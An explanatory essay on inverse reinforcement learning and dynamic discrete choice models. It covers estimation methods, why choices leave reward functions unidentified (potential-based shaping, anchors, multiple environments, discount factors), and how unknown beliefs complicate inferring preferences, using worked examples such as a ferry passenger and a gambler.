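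In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the Bellman equation again for every guess of the reward weights. Under the softmax rule, log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), so the economist can estimate the differences between action values from how often the agent chooses each action. The economist first estimates the policy and the transition probabilities from the data, then uses them to calculate, just once, what would follow each action if the agent kept following the estimated policy. The second step fits the reward weights as in an ordinary model of one-off choices.

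With this shortcut, errors in the first step carry over into the second. If the records contained only three monthly observations of buses with more than 380,000 miles, and Zurcher kept the engine each time, a simple count would put the probability of replacement at zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Zeng and colleagues warn of this kind of bias in problems with many states, where most states have little data. In a 2021 comparison by Sanghvi and others, the nested fixed point algorithm did better than two-step methods when data were limited, and all the methods did about equally well when data were plentiful.

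Listing every state is impossible when the state is a camera image or a page of text. Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, uses neural networks instead. One network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of an imitating policy, and the policy learns to produce steps that the network misclassifies as the expert's. The first network's formula contains a term for the reward, which the researchers extract after training. They don't need an explicit model of the transition probabilities, but they do have to run the imitating policy during training, usually in a simulator.

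Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 combine the two traditions:

- Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) keep Hotz and Miller's two steps but calculate what follows each action by temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that updates a forecast after every observed transition. They therefore don't need to estimate transition probabilities.
- Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, train one neural network to estimate Q and another to estimate the average value of the next state. The reward is Q minus the discounted average. The second network is there because a single observed next state may be unusually good or bad, and a method that treated this luck as an error in Q would distort the estimate. On simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with a very large number of states, their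 method matches or outperforms the alternatives.
- Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) apply adversarial IRL to people reading serialised fiction, with the text of the chapters as part of the state. They borrow the economists' device of fixing the payoff of one action, in this case setting the payoff of quitting to zero. They conclude that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones.
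- van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive confidence intervals for quantities such as the value of a policy that nobody has tried. Economists have long had such intervals for simple reward functions, but users of flexible machine-learning methods generally have not.

### Predicting a policy or training a machine

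Rust wanted to know how many engines the company would buy at different prices. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) explains that the price had barely changed for years, so Rust first estimated Zurcher's costs and then changed the price in the model.

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, which makes it hard to judge the effect of a cut from past data. In 2022 Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and three colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

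Such a simulation needs the right reward function, and Kang and colleagues think the fields differ mainly in whether they require it. Economists seek the exact reward function and make strong assumptions to identify it, including that the reward for one action is known in every state. IRL researchers have more often accepted any reward function compatible with the behaviour.

An experiment by Ziebart and colleagues shows how an engineer uses the result. They took a good controller for a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five imperfect attempts at hovering. They then inferred a cost function from these attempts and computed the best controller for it, leaving out the noise. This controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, when measured by the original cost function, which the algorithm was not given.

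That was right, because they had added the noise themselves. The bus company could do the same with Zurcher by computing the best replacement schedule for his inferred costs and following it based on mileage alone. But if Rust was right about why Zurcher's decisions varied, the company would lose everything else Zurcher knew about the engines.

### Four explanations of the same choices

Researchers disagree about what the entropy bonus represents. Gleave and Toyer explain it as a way to model "random mistakes". Rawat and Rust describe it as a direct preference for randomising, and add that it's unclear why anyone should have one. Ziebart and colleagues instead derive the choice rule from what the analyst doesn't know, and call the utilities in their model "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

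The choice of reading changes the estimate of a person's welfare. Suppose a woman has lunch at a canteen with two dishes, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With a scale of 1, the softmax rule says that she takes the better dish with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731

Her tastes vary from day to day, so the rewards are averages, and she always takes the dish she will enjoy more that day. Her expected welfare is the average of the maximum, log(e¹ + e⁰) = log 3.718 = 1.313. The visible rewards contribute 0.731. The remaining 0.582 is the average shock to the dish she chooses, which equals the entropy of her choices, −0.731 log 0.731 − 0.269 log 0.269.

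**She likes randomness.** Her tastes are the same every day, but she enjoys not having a fixed routine. The sum is again 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313, but the 0.582 now measures the pleasure she gets from being unpredictable.

**She makes mistakes.** She would always enjoy the same dish more, but she sometimes picks up the wrong plate. Entropy adds nothing to her welfare, so her expected welfare is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0 = 0.731.

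**Finding out takes effort.** The two dishes look alike, and each is equally likely to be the good one. She can study them before choosing, at a cost. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that people in this position follow the softmax rule if the cost of information equals the reduction in entropy. Her uncertainty about which dish is better starts at log 2 = 0.693 and falls to 0.582 once she has studied them enough to be right 73.1% of the time. The information costs her 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111, so her expected welfare is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620. Being certain would cost 0.693 and leave her with 0.307, less than the 0.5 she could expect from guessing.

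Now suppose the canteen starts serving her the dish with the reward of 1 every day, with no need to choose. Her expected welfare becomes 1 in every case, but whether this is an improvement depends on the explanation:

| Why her choices vary | Welfare when she chooses | Change if she always gets the dish worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Varying tastes | 1.313 | −0.313 |
| Liking for randomness | 1.313 | −0.313 |
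| Mistakes | 0.731 | +0.269 |
| Costly information | 0.620 | +0.380 |

A longer record of her lunches would not help the canteen decide. Kang notes that even a long sequence of states and actions cannot distinguish taste shocks from an entropy bonus. Zeng and colleagues discuss sequential models in which the agent incurs a penalty for departing from a default policy. If the default is to pick every action equally often, the penalty at each step is log |A| − H(π), where |A| is the number of actions. Subtracting this penalty differs from adding an entropy bonus only by the constant log |A|, which lowers the agent's welfare without changing what she does. Matějka and McKay's model, however, covers only a single choice. Rawat and Rust point out that extending it to repeated choices would require including the agent's changing beliefs in the state, because what she learns today may still be useful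 tomorrow.

An agent who allows for her future mistakes when she plans can behave differently over several steps from one who doesn't. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. Their method starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it using the observed choices, which gives a distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. They use the softmax rule, so their agent can make mistakes, but they apply it to the ordinary action values, which assume that she will choose perfectly from the next step onwards.

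Suppose a driver can take either of two roads into town, one leading to a single car park and the other to two. Every road and car park has a reward of 0, and discounting is negligible. In Bayesian IRL the two roads have the same value, so she takes each half the time. In the soft Bellman equation, the road with one car park has a value of log 1 = 0 and the other has a value of log 2 = 0.693, so she takes the second road two times out of three. This makes sense if her tastes vary, since she can pick whichever car park suits her better that day. If her choices vary only because she makes errors, the second car park is of no use to her, and an agent who followed the soft equation would be planning as though her future errors would benefit her.

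Rawat and Rust criticise Bayesian IRL for giving the three complete routes unequal probabilities (a half, a quarter and a quarter), whereas maximum causal entropy gives each a third. But we would expect unequal probabilities if the driver gets nothing from the extra choice. Rust objected in 1987 that an optimiser should not randomly depart from her own plan. That objection also applies to Bayesian IRL, though it is weaker against a model of people who don't foresee their own lapses.

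Some early IRL experiments used a cruder kind of error. In the version that O'Briant tests, the agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. A driver like this would take the slower of two roads on 15% of mornings, whether it was one minute slower or twenty, so the frequency of her errors wouldn't depend on how much she minded the delay. Under the softmax rule, errors become rarer as the stakes rise, so an analyst can infer from their frequency how much is at stake. In O'Briant's simulations, the size of the rewards could not be determined with the cruder errors, but it could be with Rust's kind of shock.

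An analyst could in principle use the driver's choice of road to tell unforeseen mistakes from varying tastes, but only if the analyst already knows that the roads are equally good. Otherwise, if the driver takes the second road two times out of three, an analyst who assumes she makes mistakes can give that road an extra reward of 0.693 and fit her choices just as well as one who assumes her tastes vary.

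## How much of a reward function can choices pin down?

In the car-park example, analysts could disagree about the driver's rewards because they disagreed about why her choices vary. Suppose instead they know that she plans rationally, follows the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation, and understands how the world works. They also know her discount factor and have unlimited data on her choices. Her reward function is still not identified, meaning that the data and assumptions don't determine a single answer. Infinitely many reward functions fit her behaviour equally well, and some of them lead to opposite predictions about what she will do when circumstances change.

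With the scale of the shocks set to 1, the observer can calculate the difference between any two action values in the same state from how often the agent chooses each action, as Hotz and Miller did. The observer can't calculate the level of those values, because the agent would choose exactly as before if every action value in a state rose by 5. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how many numbers the choices leave undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one for each state.

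### Equivalent rewards

Let h(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state. If a reward function r fits the agent's choices, so does

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E averages over the states that action a may lead to. The extra terms work like a loan. When the agent moves to s′, she receives βh(s′) in advance. One step later she repays h(s′), which after discounting is worth exactly what she received. Over a whole path the loans cancel, except for the repayment of h in the starting state, which she owes whatever she does. Every action value in state s therefore falls by h(s), and the differences between them stay the same.

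Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this transformation in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping. Engineers use it to give a learning program hints without changing which policy is best. It makes inference harder because choices can't distinguish a reward function from its transformed versions. As Kang explains, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that these versions are essentially the only other reward functions that produce the same choices, and Cao and colleagues proved the same for maximum entropy models.

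### The two-place example

Place 1 is the mainland and place 2 is an island. Each day a woman stays where she is or takes the ferry across, and β is 0.9. On the mainland, the reward is 0 for staying and −1 for travelling. On the island, the reward is 1 for staying and 0 for returning. If h is 0 on the mainland and 10 on the island, the transformed reward for travelling to the island is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and the transformed reward for staying there is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

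| Place and action | Island reward function | Ferry reward function | log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Mainland, travel | −1 | 8 | −0.50 |
| Island, stay | 1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Island, return | 0 | −10 | −2.51 |

Under all three reward functions, the woman leaves the mainland with probability 0.60 on any day she is there, and stays on the island with probability 0.92. Under the island reward function, she puts up with the crossing because she likes being on the island. Under the ferry reward function, she enjoys only the outward crossing. She rarely goes back to repeat it, because the return trip has a reward of −10 and another outward crossing the next day is worth only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

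Suppose fog now forces every ferry from the mainland to turn back, and she knows it. Boarding and staying at home then lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. She boards with probability e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.27 under the island reward function and 0.9997 under the ferry reward function. If she always took the best action, these probabilities would be 0 and 1.

The last column of the table is log π, the trivial estimate from earlier. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so with these rewards V(s) = log 1 = 0 everywhere. Under this estimate, each action's appeal to the woman comes entirely from its immediate payoff. It predicts that she boards 60% of the time in fog, just as she did before, because it is only a copy of her policy written as a reward function.

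The predictions differ because these reward functions assign a reward for boarding, whatever happens next. The ferry reward of 8 combines −1 for the crossing and 9 for reaching the island. If the observer assigned the 9 only on arrival, the reward for taking a ferry that turned back would be −1, and the predictions would agree. Ng, Harada and Russell's original result was about rewards of this kind, which depend on where the agent ends up, and it holds in every environment with the same discount factor. But as long as every ferry arrives, the observer can't tell from her choices whether the reward is for boarding or for arriving.

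### Fixing the reward of one action

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to assume that the reward for one action, the anchor action a_s, is already known in every state. Kang's proof shows how this helps. Since log π(a_s | s) = Q(s, a_s) − V(s), the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = r(s, a_s) − log π(a_s | s) + β E[V(s′)]

where E now averages over the states that the anchor action may lead to. This gives one linear equation for each unknown value, and the equations always have a single solution. The remaining rewards follow from

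r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)]

An economist studying the ferry might regard staying put as doing nothing and set its reward to 0 in both places. On the mainland, V = 0.927 + 0.9V, so V is 9.27. On the island, V = 0.085 + 0.9V, so V is 0.85. The reward for travelling to the island is then −0.504 + 9.27 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 8. If the woman really likes the island, the economist has recovered the ferry reward function by mistake. The economist would have got the right answer by instead setting the rewards for staying on the mainland and returning to it to 0.

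Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any behaviour. This also makes it dangerous, since no record of choices from a single environment can show that the anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". It is most credible when something besides choices supports it. For example, a reader who gives up a serial plausibly gets nothing more from it. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the known quantity can be the average reward under some reference policy instead of the reward of a single action. An economist might take that average from a separate dataset that records payoffs.

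Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, simulate the effect of a wrong assumption in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. An economist who sees only entries and exits has to assume a value for the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating, or the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves. Economists usually set one of these to zero because data on entry costs and scrap values are rare. If fixed costs are set to zero when they are actually positive, operating looks too profitable. The estimated entry costs must then be high to account for why more firms don't enter, and the estimated scrap values must be high to account for why any leave. If the economist uses this model to predict the effect of a subsidy that cuts entry costs by some percentage, firms appear to profit from entering and leaving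 repeatedly.

Setting scrap values to zero makes entry look less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry cost must be low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. If the estimate is negative, a percentage cut in the cost makes entry less attractive, so the model can predict that a subsidy of this kind will discourage entry.

Sometimes an economist can observe the value of a state directly. In Scott's model of American farmland, owners decide whether to plant crops, and changing the use of a field is costly. Scott set some of the switching costs to zero because he had little to guide the choice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices as a measure of V. Once V is known, the formula above gives every reward without an anchor. They rejected Scott's assumption that those switching costs were zero, although their test also relies on assumptions about the land market.

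### Restricting the form of the reward function

Economists also narrow the possibilities by assuming a formula with a few unknown parameters. Suppose the woman gets w for each day that she begins on the island and loses c for each crossing, in either direction, while a day at home on the mainland is worth 0. Of the equivalent reward functions, only the island reward function has this form, with w = 1 and c = 1. The ferry reward function doesn't fit because it makes a crossing worth 8 on the way out and −10 on the way back.

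The formula relies on the assumption that the crossing is equally unpleasant both ways. If she is seasick only on the way out, the estimates are wrong, and in this small example the observer can't detect the error from her choices, because whatever the two choice probabilities are, some w and c will fit them. With more states than parameters, the observer can usually test the formula.

A stronger restriction makes the reward depend only on where the agent is. Choices can contradict this restriction even with only two places. Under it, crossing itself would carry no penalty, so the attraction of the island over the mainland would be 0.9(V₂ − V₁) wherever she was choosing from, where V₁ is the value of the mainland and V₂ is the value of the island. An observer would infer a figure of 0.42 from her choices on the mainland but 2.42 from her choices on the island, and so would have to reject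 the restriction.

Adversarial IRL, which separates a reward term from a shaping term, relies on this restriction that the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which the method's designers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy learned by adversarial imitation failed completely, but with the reward from adversarial IRL, the ant learned a new way of crawling. Kang shows that the guarantee behind the method also requires that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the states be suitably connected, and that training reach its exact theoretical end point. If any of these conditions fails, the reward term may include some of the shaping. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward was good enough to transfer to the disabled ant, but not that it was the true reward.

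### Watching the agent in more than one environment

The observer can solve the identification problem in the ferry example by watching the woman both with and without fog. If she boards on 27% of foggy days, the ferry reward function is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments that differ in the right way are enough to identify the reward up to an additive constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if two shaping functions, one applied in each environment, can produce the same transformed reward and at least one of them does more than add a constant.

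Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that an observer can run before collecting any choices. The observer arranges the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors in a matrix with two columns for each state, and calculates its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of columns. The ferry in clear weather and in fog passes the test, because its matrix has four columns and rank 3. All 100 pairs of randomly generated environments that they tried also passed. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares from experts whose moves went astray at two different rates.

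The environments can differ in other ways:

- **Patience.** Two people who differ only in their discount factors will do if their actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. The ferry satisfies this condition. The observer must know both discount factors.
- **A deadline.** Suppose that the woman's holiday ends on a known date and nothing after it depends on where she is. On the last day she gains nothing by reaching the island, so she boards with probability 0.27 if she dislikes the crossing and 0.9997 if she loves it. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which observing behaviour up to such a deadline identifies a reward that is the same every day.

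All of these methods assume that the reward function stays the same. A crossing that ends in fog must be as unpleasant as one that ends on the island. When the observer compares different people, those people must have the same tastes and make equally noisy choices. The environments also can't be too similar, because small errors in the estimated probabilities would then become large errors in the reward.

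Some parts of a reward function remain hidden however many environments the observer sees. Suppose the woman hates rain. Nothing she does affects whether it rains, so her dislike lowers the value of every action by the same amount and never changes her choice. Economists call a variable like this exogenous. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes one, observing more experts can never fully identify the reward. Exogenous variables are common in economic models, and include customer demand, stock prices and the weather.

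The observer may still predict what people will do. In a 400-state version of the grid with a changing wind, Rolland and colleagues found that four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to predict the best policy under any other distribution. They also studied a standard model of how firms invest, in which productivity varies for reasons outside the firm's control. Two environments left much of the reward undetermined but were enough to predict investment when productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover all three weights exactly.

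### How much the future counts

So far we have assumed that the discount factor β is known. It also cannot be inferred from choices alone, because the trivial reward estimate log π fits them at every value of β. This estimate makes the value of every state 0, so changing β has no effect.

To estimate β, economists look for something that changes the future without changing today's payoff. Suppose the woman hears that the island will hold a festival tomorrow. The news doesn't change how pleasant today's crossing is. If she cares only about today, the news won't affect her choice, and the more weight she gives to tomorrow, the more likely she is to cross. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that two situations like these have the same immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that each exclusion restriction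 produces an equation in which β is the only unknown.

The equation may have more than one solution. Suppose that crossing today would bring the woman an extra payoff of 1 tomorrow, from the festival, and of −1 the day after, from helping to clear up. The news then raises the value of crossing by β − β². If the observer infers from her choices that the value rose by 0.2, β could be about 0.28 or 0.72. A rise of 0.3 would not fit any discount factor, because β − β² is never more than 0.25. So an exclusion restriction, unlike an anchor, can conflict with the data.

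A model of people who give the present special weight needs two discount parameters, one for the step from today to tomorrow and one for every later step. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't tell which reward function is right may not need to know. Kalouptsidi and colleagues call a prediction identified if every reward function that fits the data implies it. Two kinds of change pass this test:

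- **Adding a known amount to a payoff.** A surcharge worth 1 on the outward ferry lowers the reward for travelling from −1 to −2, or from 8 to 7. The two functions still differ by the same shaping terms, so they agree that she will leave the mainland on 55% of days instead of 60%.
- **Removing an action.** If the ferry company stops running return trips, both functions predict that she will leave the mainland on 57% of the days she is there.

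The surcharge has to be in the same units as the rewards, so an economist who knows it only in pounds must first work out how much reward a pound is worth to the person making the choices.

The two reward functions give different predictions when a payoff changes by a percentage. If a subsidy halves the payoff of travelling, it rises from −1 to −0.5 under the island reward function, and the woman travels on 63% of days. Under the ferry reward function, it falls from 8 to 4, and she travels on 39%. Predictions also usually fail when the transition probabilities change, as they do in fog, or when an economist asks how one group would behave with another group's payoffs. Assuming the right formula for the reward can make many of these predictions correct.

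In the farmland study, Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared Scott's original model with the one that used resale prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But the models predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in replanting costs, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that even log π can be used as the reward when comparing policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between two policies doesn't depend on h. Suppose the woman starts on the mainland and the observer compares staying there for ever with travelling today and then staying on the island, ignoring the shocks. With the island reward function, the totals are 0 and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With the ferry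 reward function, they are 0 and 8. With log π, they are −9.27 and −1.27, so the difference is 8 in all three cases.

To work out how a change affects people's welfare, we have to predict what they will do, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this isn't enough. An observer might predict perfectly how the woman would behave in a drier climate without knowing how much better off she would be, because the observer can't tell from her choices how much she minds the rain.

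When a prediction isn't identified, an economist can report the range of predictions that fit the observed choices. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues provide ways to calculate such ranges for behaviour and average welfare in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. Even a weak assumption can narrow the ranges a great deal. For example, if the observer of the ferry assumes only that a crossing is no more enjoyable in itself than a day at home, the predicted share of foggy days on which the woman boards a ferry that turns back is at most half.

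### The scale of a reward

If a person's rewards and the scale σ of her shocks both doubled, she would choose exactly as before. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set σ to 1, as most researchers do, and measure rewards in units of σ.

This is harmless when the observer compares one person's rewards with one another. Under the island reward function, a crossing lowers the woman's reward by as much as a day on the island raises it over a day on the mainland, whatever σ is. It matters when the observer compares two people. Suppose Ann and Ben eat at a canteen that serves fish and pasta. Ann chooses fish 73% of the time, and Ben chooses pasta 88% of the time. With σ set to 1 for both, the difference in reward between the dishes is 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben. If the canteen can serve only one dish and adds up these rewards, it will serve pasta. But if Ann's σ is actually 10 and Ben's is 1, her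 difference is 10, and the canteen should serve fish. Ann's choices could be less predictable than Ben's because her average preference between the dishes is weaker, or because her tastes vary more from day to day.

The observer can't compare levels of reward between people either. Adding 100 to all of Ann's rewards wouldn't change any of her choices, so they don't show whether she enjoys lunch more than Ben does. Someone who always takes the best action reveals even less about intensity, because multiplying all her rewards by any positive number leaves her behaviour the same.

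Prices offer a common unit. If Harold Zurcher's estimated cost of replacing an engine were 10 units and the engine cost $8,000, each unit would be worth $800 to the bus company. Similarly, an observer could vary the price of fish to find out whether Ann or Ben would pay more to have their dish. But if Ben is much richer than Ann, he may pay more even if his dish matters less to him than hers does to her. A canteen that sets σ to 1 for everyone and adds up the rewards assumes instead that a typical change of taste matters equally to everyone, which no record of their lunches can test.

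## Can choices reveal values when beliefs are unknown?

The observer knew that the ferry passenger knew whether her ferry would arrive. But people often act on beliefs that are false or that nobody else can see. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who assumes that Sam knows what is on the spoon will conclude that she likes wasabi and wrongly expect her to eat it again.

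Philosophers of economics use cases like this to argue that a preference can't just be a pattern in someone's choices, because even with a complete record of Sam's choices, we would still need to know what she believed to work out what she prefers. IRL faces the same problem in practice, since a record of states and actions doesn't include beliefs.

### One choice, many explanations

Suppose Sam's reward is 1 for eating a spoonful of avocado, −10 for eating a spoonful of wasabi and 0 for leaving the spoon alone. If she thinks there is a 95% chance that the spoon holds avocado and a 5% chance that it holds wasabi, her expected reward from eating is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. Someone who knows that the spoon holds wasabi has the same expected reward if their reward for eating wasabi is 0.45. Under the softmax rule with a scale of 1, both eat with probability 0.61.

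The same trick works in any MDP. Let b(s′ | s, a) be the agent's own beliefs about what follows each action, and let p(s′ | s, a) be any other beliefs that an observer might attribute to her. The observer can explain her behaviour perfectly with the reward function

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ [ b(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′)

The added term is the difference between the future value she expects and the future value the observer thinks she expects. It leaves every action value unchanged, so her policy stays the same.

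Take the driver who cares only about minutes. The bridge jams on one morning in ten, but she believes that it jams on one in two. She therefore expects the second leg to take 30 minutes on average, when it really takes 14, and she drives along the river. An observer who credits her with the right odds can reproduce her action value of −32 for the bridge by changing the reward for its first leg from −5 to

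−5 + 0.9 × (−30 + 14) = −19.4

The observer has mistaken the driver's false belief that the bridge often jams for a strong dislike of the road to it. If the local radio station now reports how rarely the bridge jams, a driver who held that false belief will switch to the bridge, but a driver who dislikes the road will not.

Beliefs also add many unknowns. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the agent's choices already provide too few numbers to determine the 20 rewards, and its beliefs about transitions add another 180 unknowns.

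### Rational expectations

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. An economist with enough data can then estimate those probabilities from observed transitions and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption.

The assumption that people's beliefs are accurate is easier to defend for some people than for others. Harold Zurcher had watched his buses' mileage rise month after month, so he probably had a good idea of how fast it would keep rising. The driver takes the bridge about a dozen times a year. With jams on one trip in ten, she should meet about one a year. If she happened to meet two in her first month, she could take a long time to learn that this was unusual, because expecting jams makes her use the bridge less.

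Model-free IRL methods don't estimate transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that they still implicitly assume rational expectations. The assumption is easy to overlook because no part of the algorithm represents a belief. A method like that of Kang and colleagues learns the value of what comes next from the states that actually followed, whereas the driver chose her route according to what she expected to follow. The bridge is clear nine times in ten in the data, so with unlimited data and her true action values, the method would return the same −19.4 as before.

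### Finding the belief first

An observer can sometimes find a situation in which it is obvious what a person wants, work out her beliefs from what she does there, and use those beliefs to interpret her other choices. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), illustrate this with a woman who bets on a fair coin. They assume that she wants more money and doesn't care in itself how the coin lands. She makes these choices:

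| Previous flips | Bet she takes | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |

After three heads, she turns down an even chance of $120 on heads or $90 on tails for an even chance of $120 on tails or $85 on heads. No attitude to risk can explain this if she knows that the odds are even. If she simply maximises her expected winnings, she must think that tails has a probability above 35/65, or 0.54. After three tails, she must think the same about heads. She seems to commit the gambler's fallacy of thinking that after a run of one result the other is "due".

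She then chooses between gambles whose prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she prefers 4 oranges on heads and 4 apples on tails to 5 apples on heads and 5 oranges on tails. When she has seen no flips, she chooses the gamble with five pieces of fruit from each pair.

Both times, she gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side of the coin that she thinks is due. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds will be puzzled that she sometimes wants less fruit. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more than apples, and would choose oranges if no coin were involved. In their terms, her behaviour reveals this preference without implementing it, because the gambles she chooses give her the same even chance of oranges as the ones she turned down, with less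 fruit.

How much more she must like oranges depends on how strongly she believes in the fallacy. Suppose that five oranges are worth exactly five times as much to her as one, and likewise for apples. If she thinks tails has a probability of 0.7 after three heads, an orange must be worth at least 1.8 apples to her. If she thinks the probability is 0.6, an orange must be worth at least 3.5 apples.

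Knowing about her mistake also changes our view of what would be good for her. Suppose that coin A has just landed heads three times, and she can choose between the two bets in the first row of the table. Coin B is new, and its bets pay $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or $84 on heads and $120 on tails. Coin B's bets pay slightly less, but she would choose the better one and win $104.50 on average. With coin A, she would choose the worse bet and win $102.50 on average. If offered both coins, she might still pick A, because its bets pay more and she thinks she can predict it.

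Kőszegi and Rabin set out the general method in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). The economist starts with a weak assumption about preferences that almost anyone would accept, such as that people want more money. Given that assumption, people's bets reveal their beliefs, which the economist compares with the true probabilities. If the two differ, the economist looks for a theory of the mistake that explains behaviour in as many other settings as possible.

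The bets can measure a belief exactly. Before a coin flip, the woman names a cutoff q between 0 and 1, and a computer draws a number r at random from the same range. If r is below q, she bets on tails and wins a dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. Otherwise she bets on heads and wins a dollar with probability r if heads comes up. If she believes that tails has probability p, the bet on tails gives her a chance p(1 − r) of winning, and the bet on heads gives her (1 − p)r. The first is larger exactly when r is below p, so her best cutoff is p, the probability she actually assigns to tails.

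Kőszegi and Rabin suggest using bets like this to study small investors who lose much of their return to trading costs. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly expect the shares they buy to do better than others. If they also bet on those shares when given the chance, that would be strong evidence of a mistake.

The woman's choices alone do not prove that she is mistaken. She may like betting on tails after three heads and on heads after three tails. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a theory based on such tastes can always reproduce the behaviour. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it also predicts what she will do in new situations, such as the choice between apples and oranges. A taste for betting on a change would not predict her choice of fruit if it applied only to money.

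### Tennis players who want to win

In professional tennis, the reward seems obvious. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) study whether top male players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. They assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. They use match records to estimate how likely each kind of serve is to land in and to win the point, depending on the score and the directions of earlier serves. They then look for beliefs about these probabilities that would make the players' actual serves close to optimal.

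A server who wants only to win, and who varies his direction, must think the directions are about equally good, but match records suggest they aren't. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic. Anderson and colleagues calculate that he could have won about 92% by always choosing the best direction, assuming Djokovic didn't adapt, which he eventually would. They conclude that the players' main problem is false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and that the players respond nearly optimally to those beliefs.

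The beliefs they infer depend heavily on how far ahead they assume a player thinks. If Nadal plans the whole service game when he serves to Roger Federer, the inferred beliefs imply that he will win 64% of these games. If he thinks only about the current point, they imply 81%. He actually won 79%. For seven of the ten pairs of players, one of the two short-sighted models fitted best, and the whole-game model fitted best for only one. So even when the reward is known, an observer needs an assumption about planning to infer beliefs from choices. The estimates also depend on the results of the serves, because the statistical method fits a single set of probabilities to both where the players served and what happened to those serves. This pulls the inferred beliefs towards the truth.

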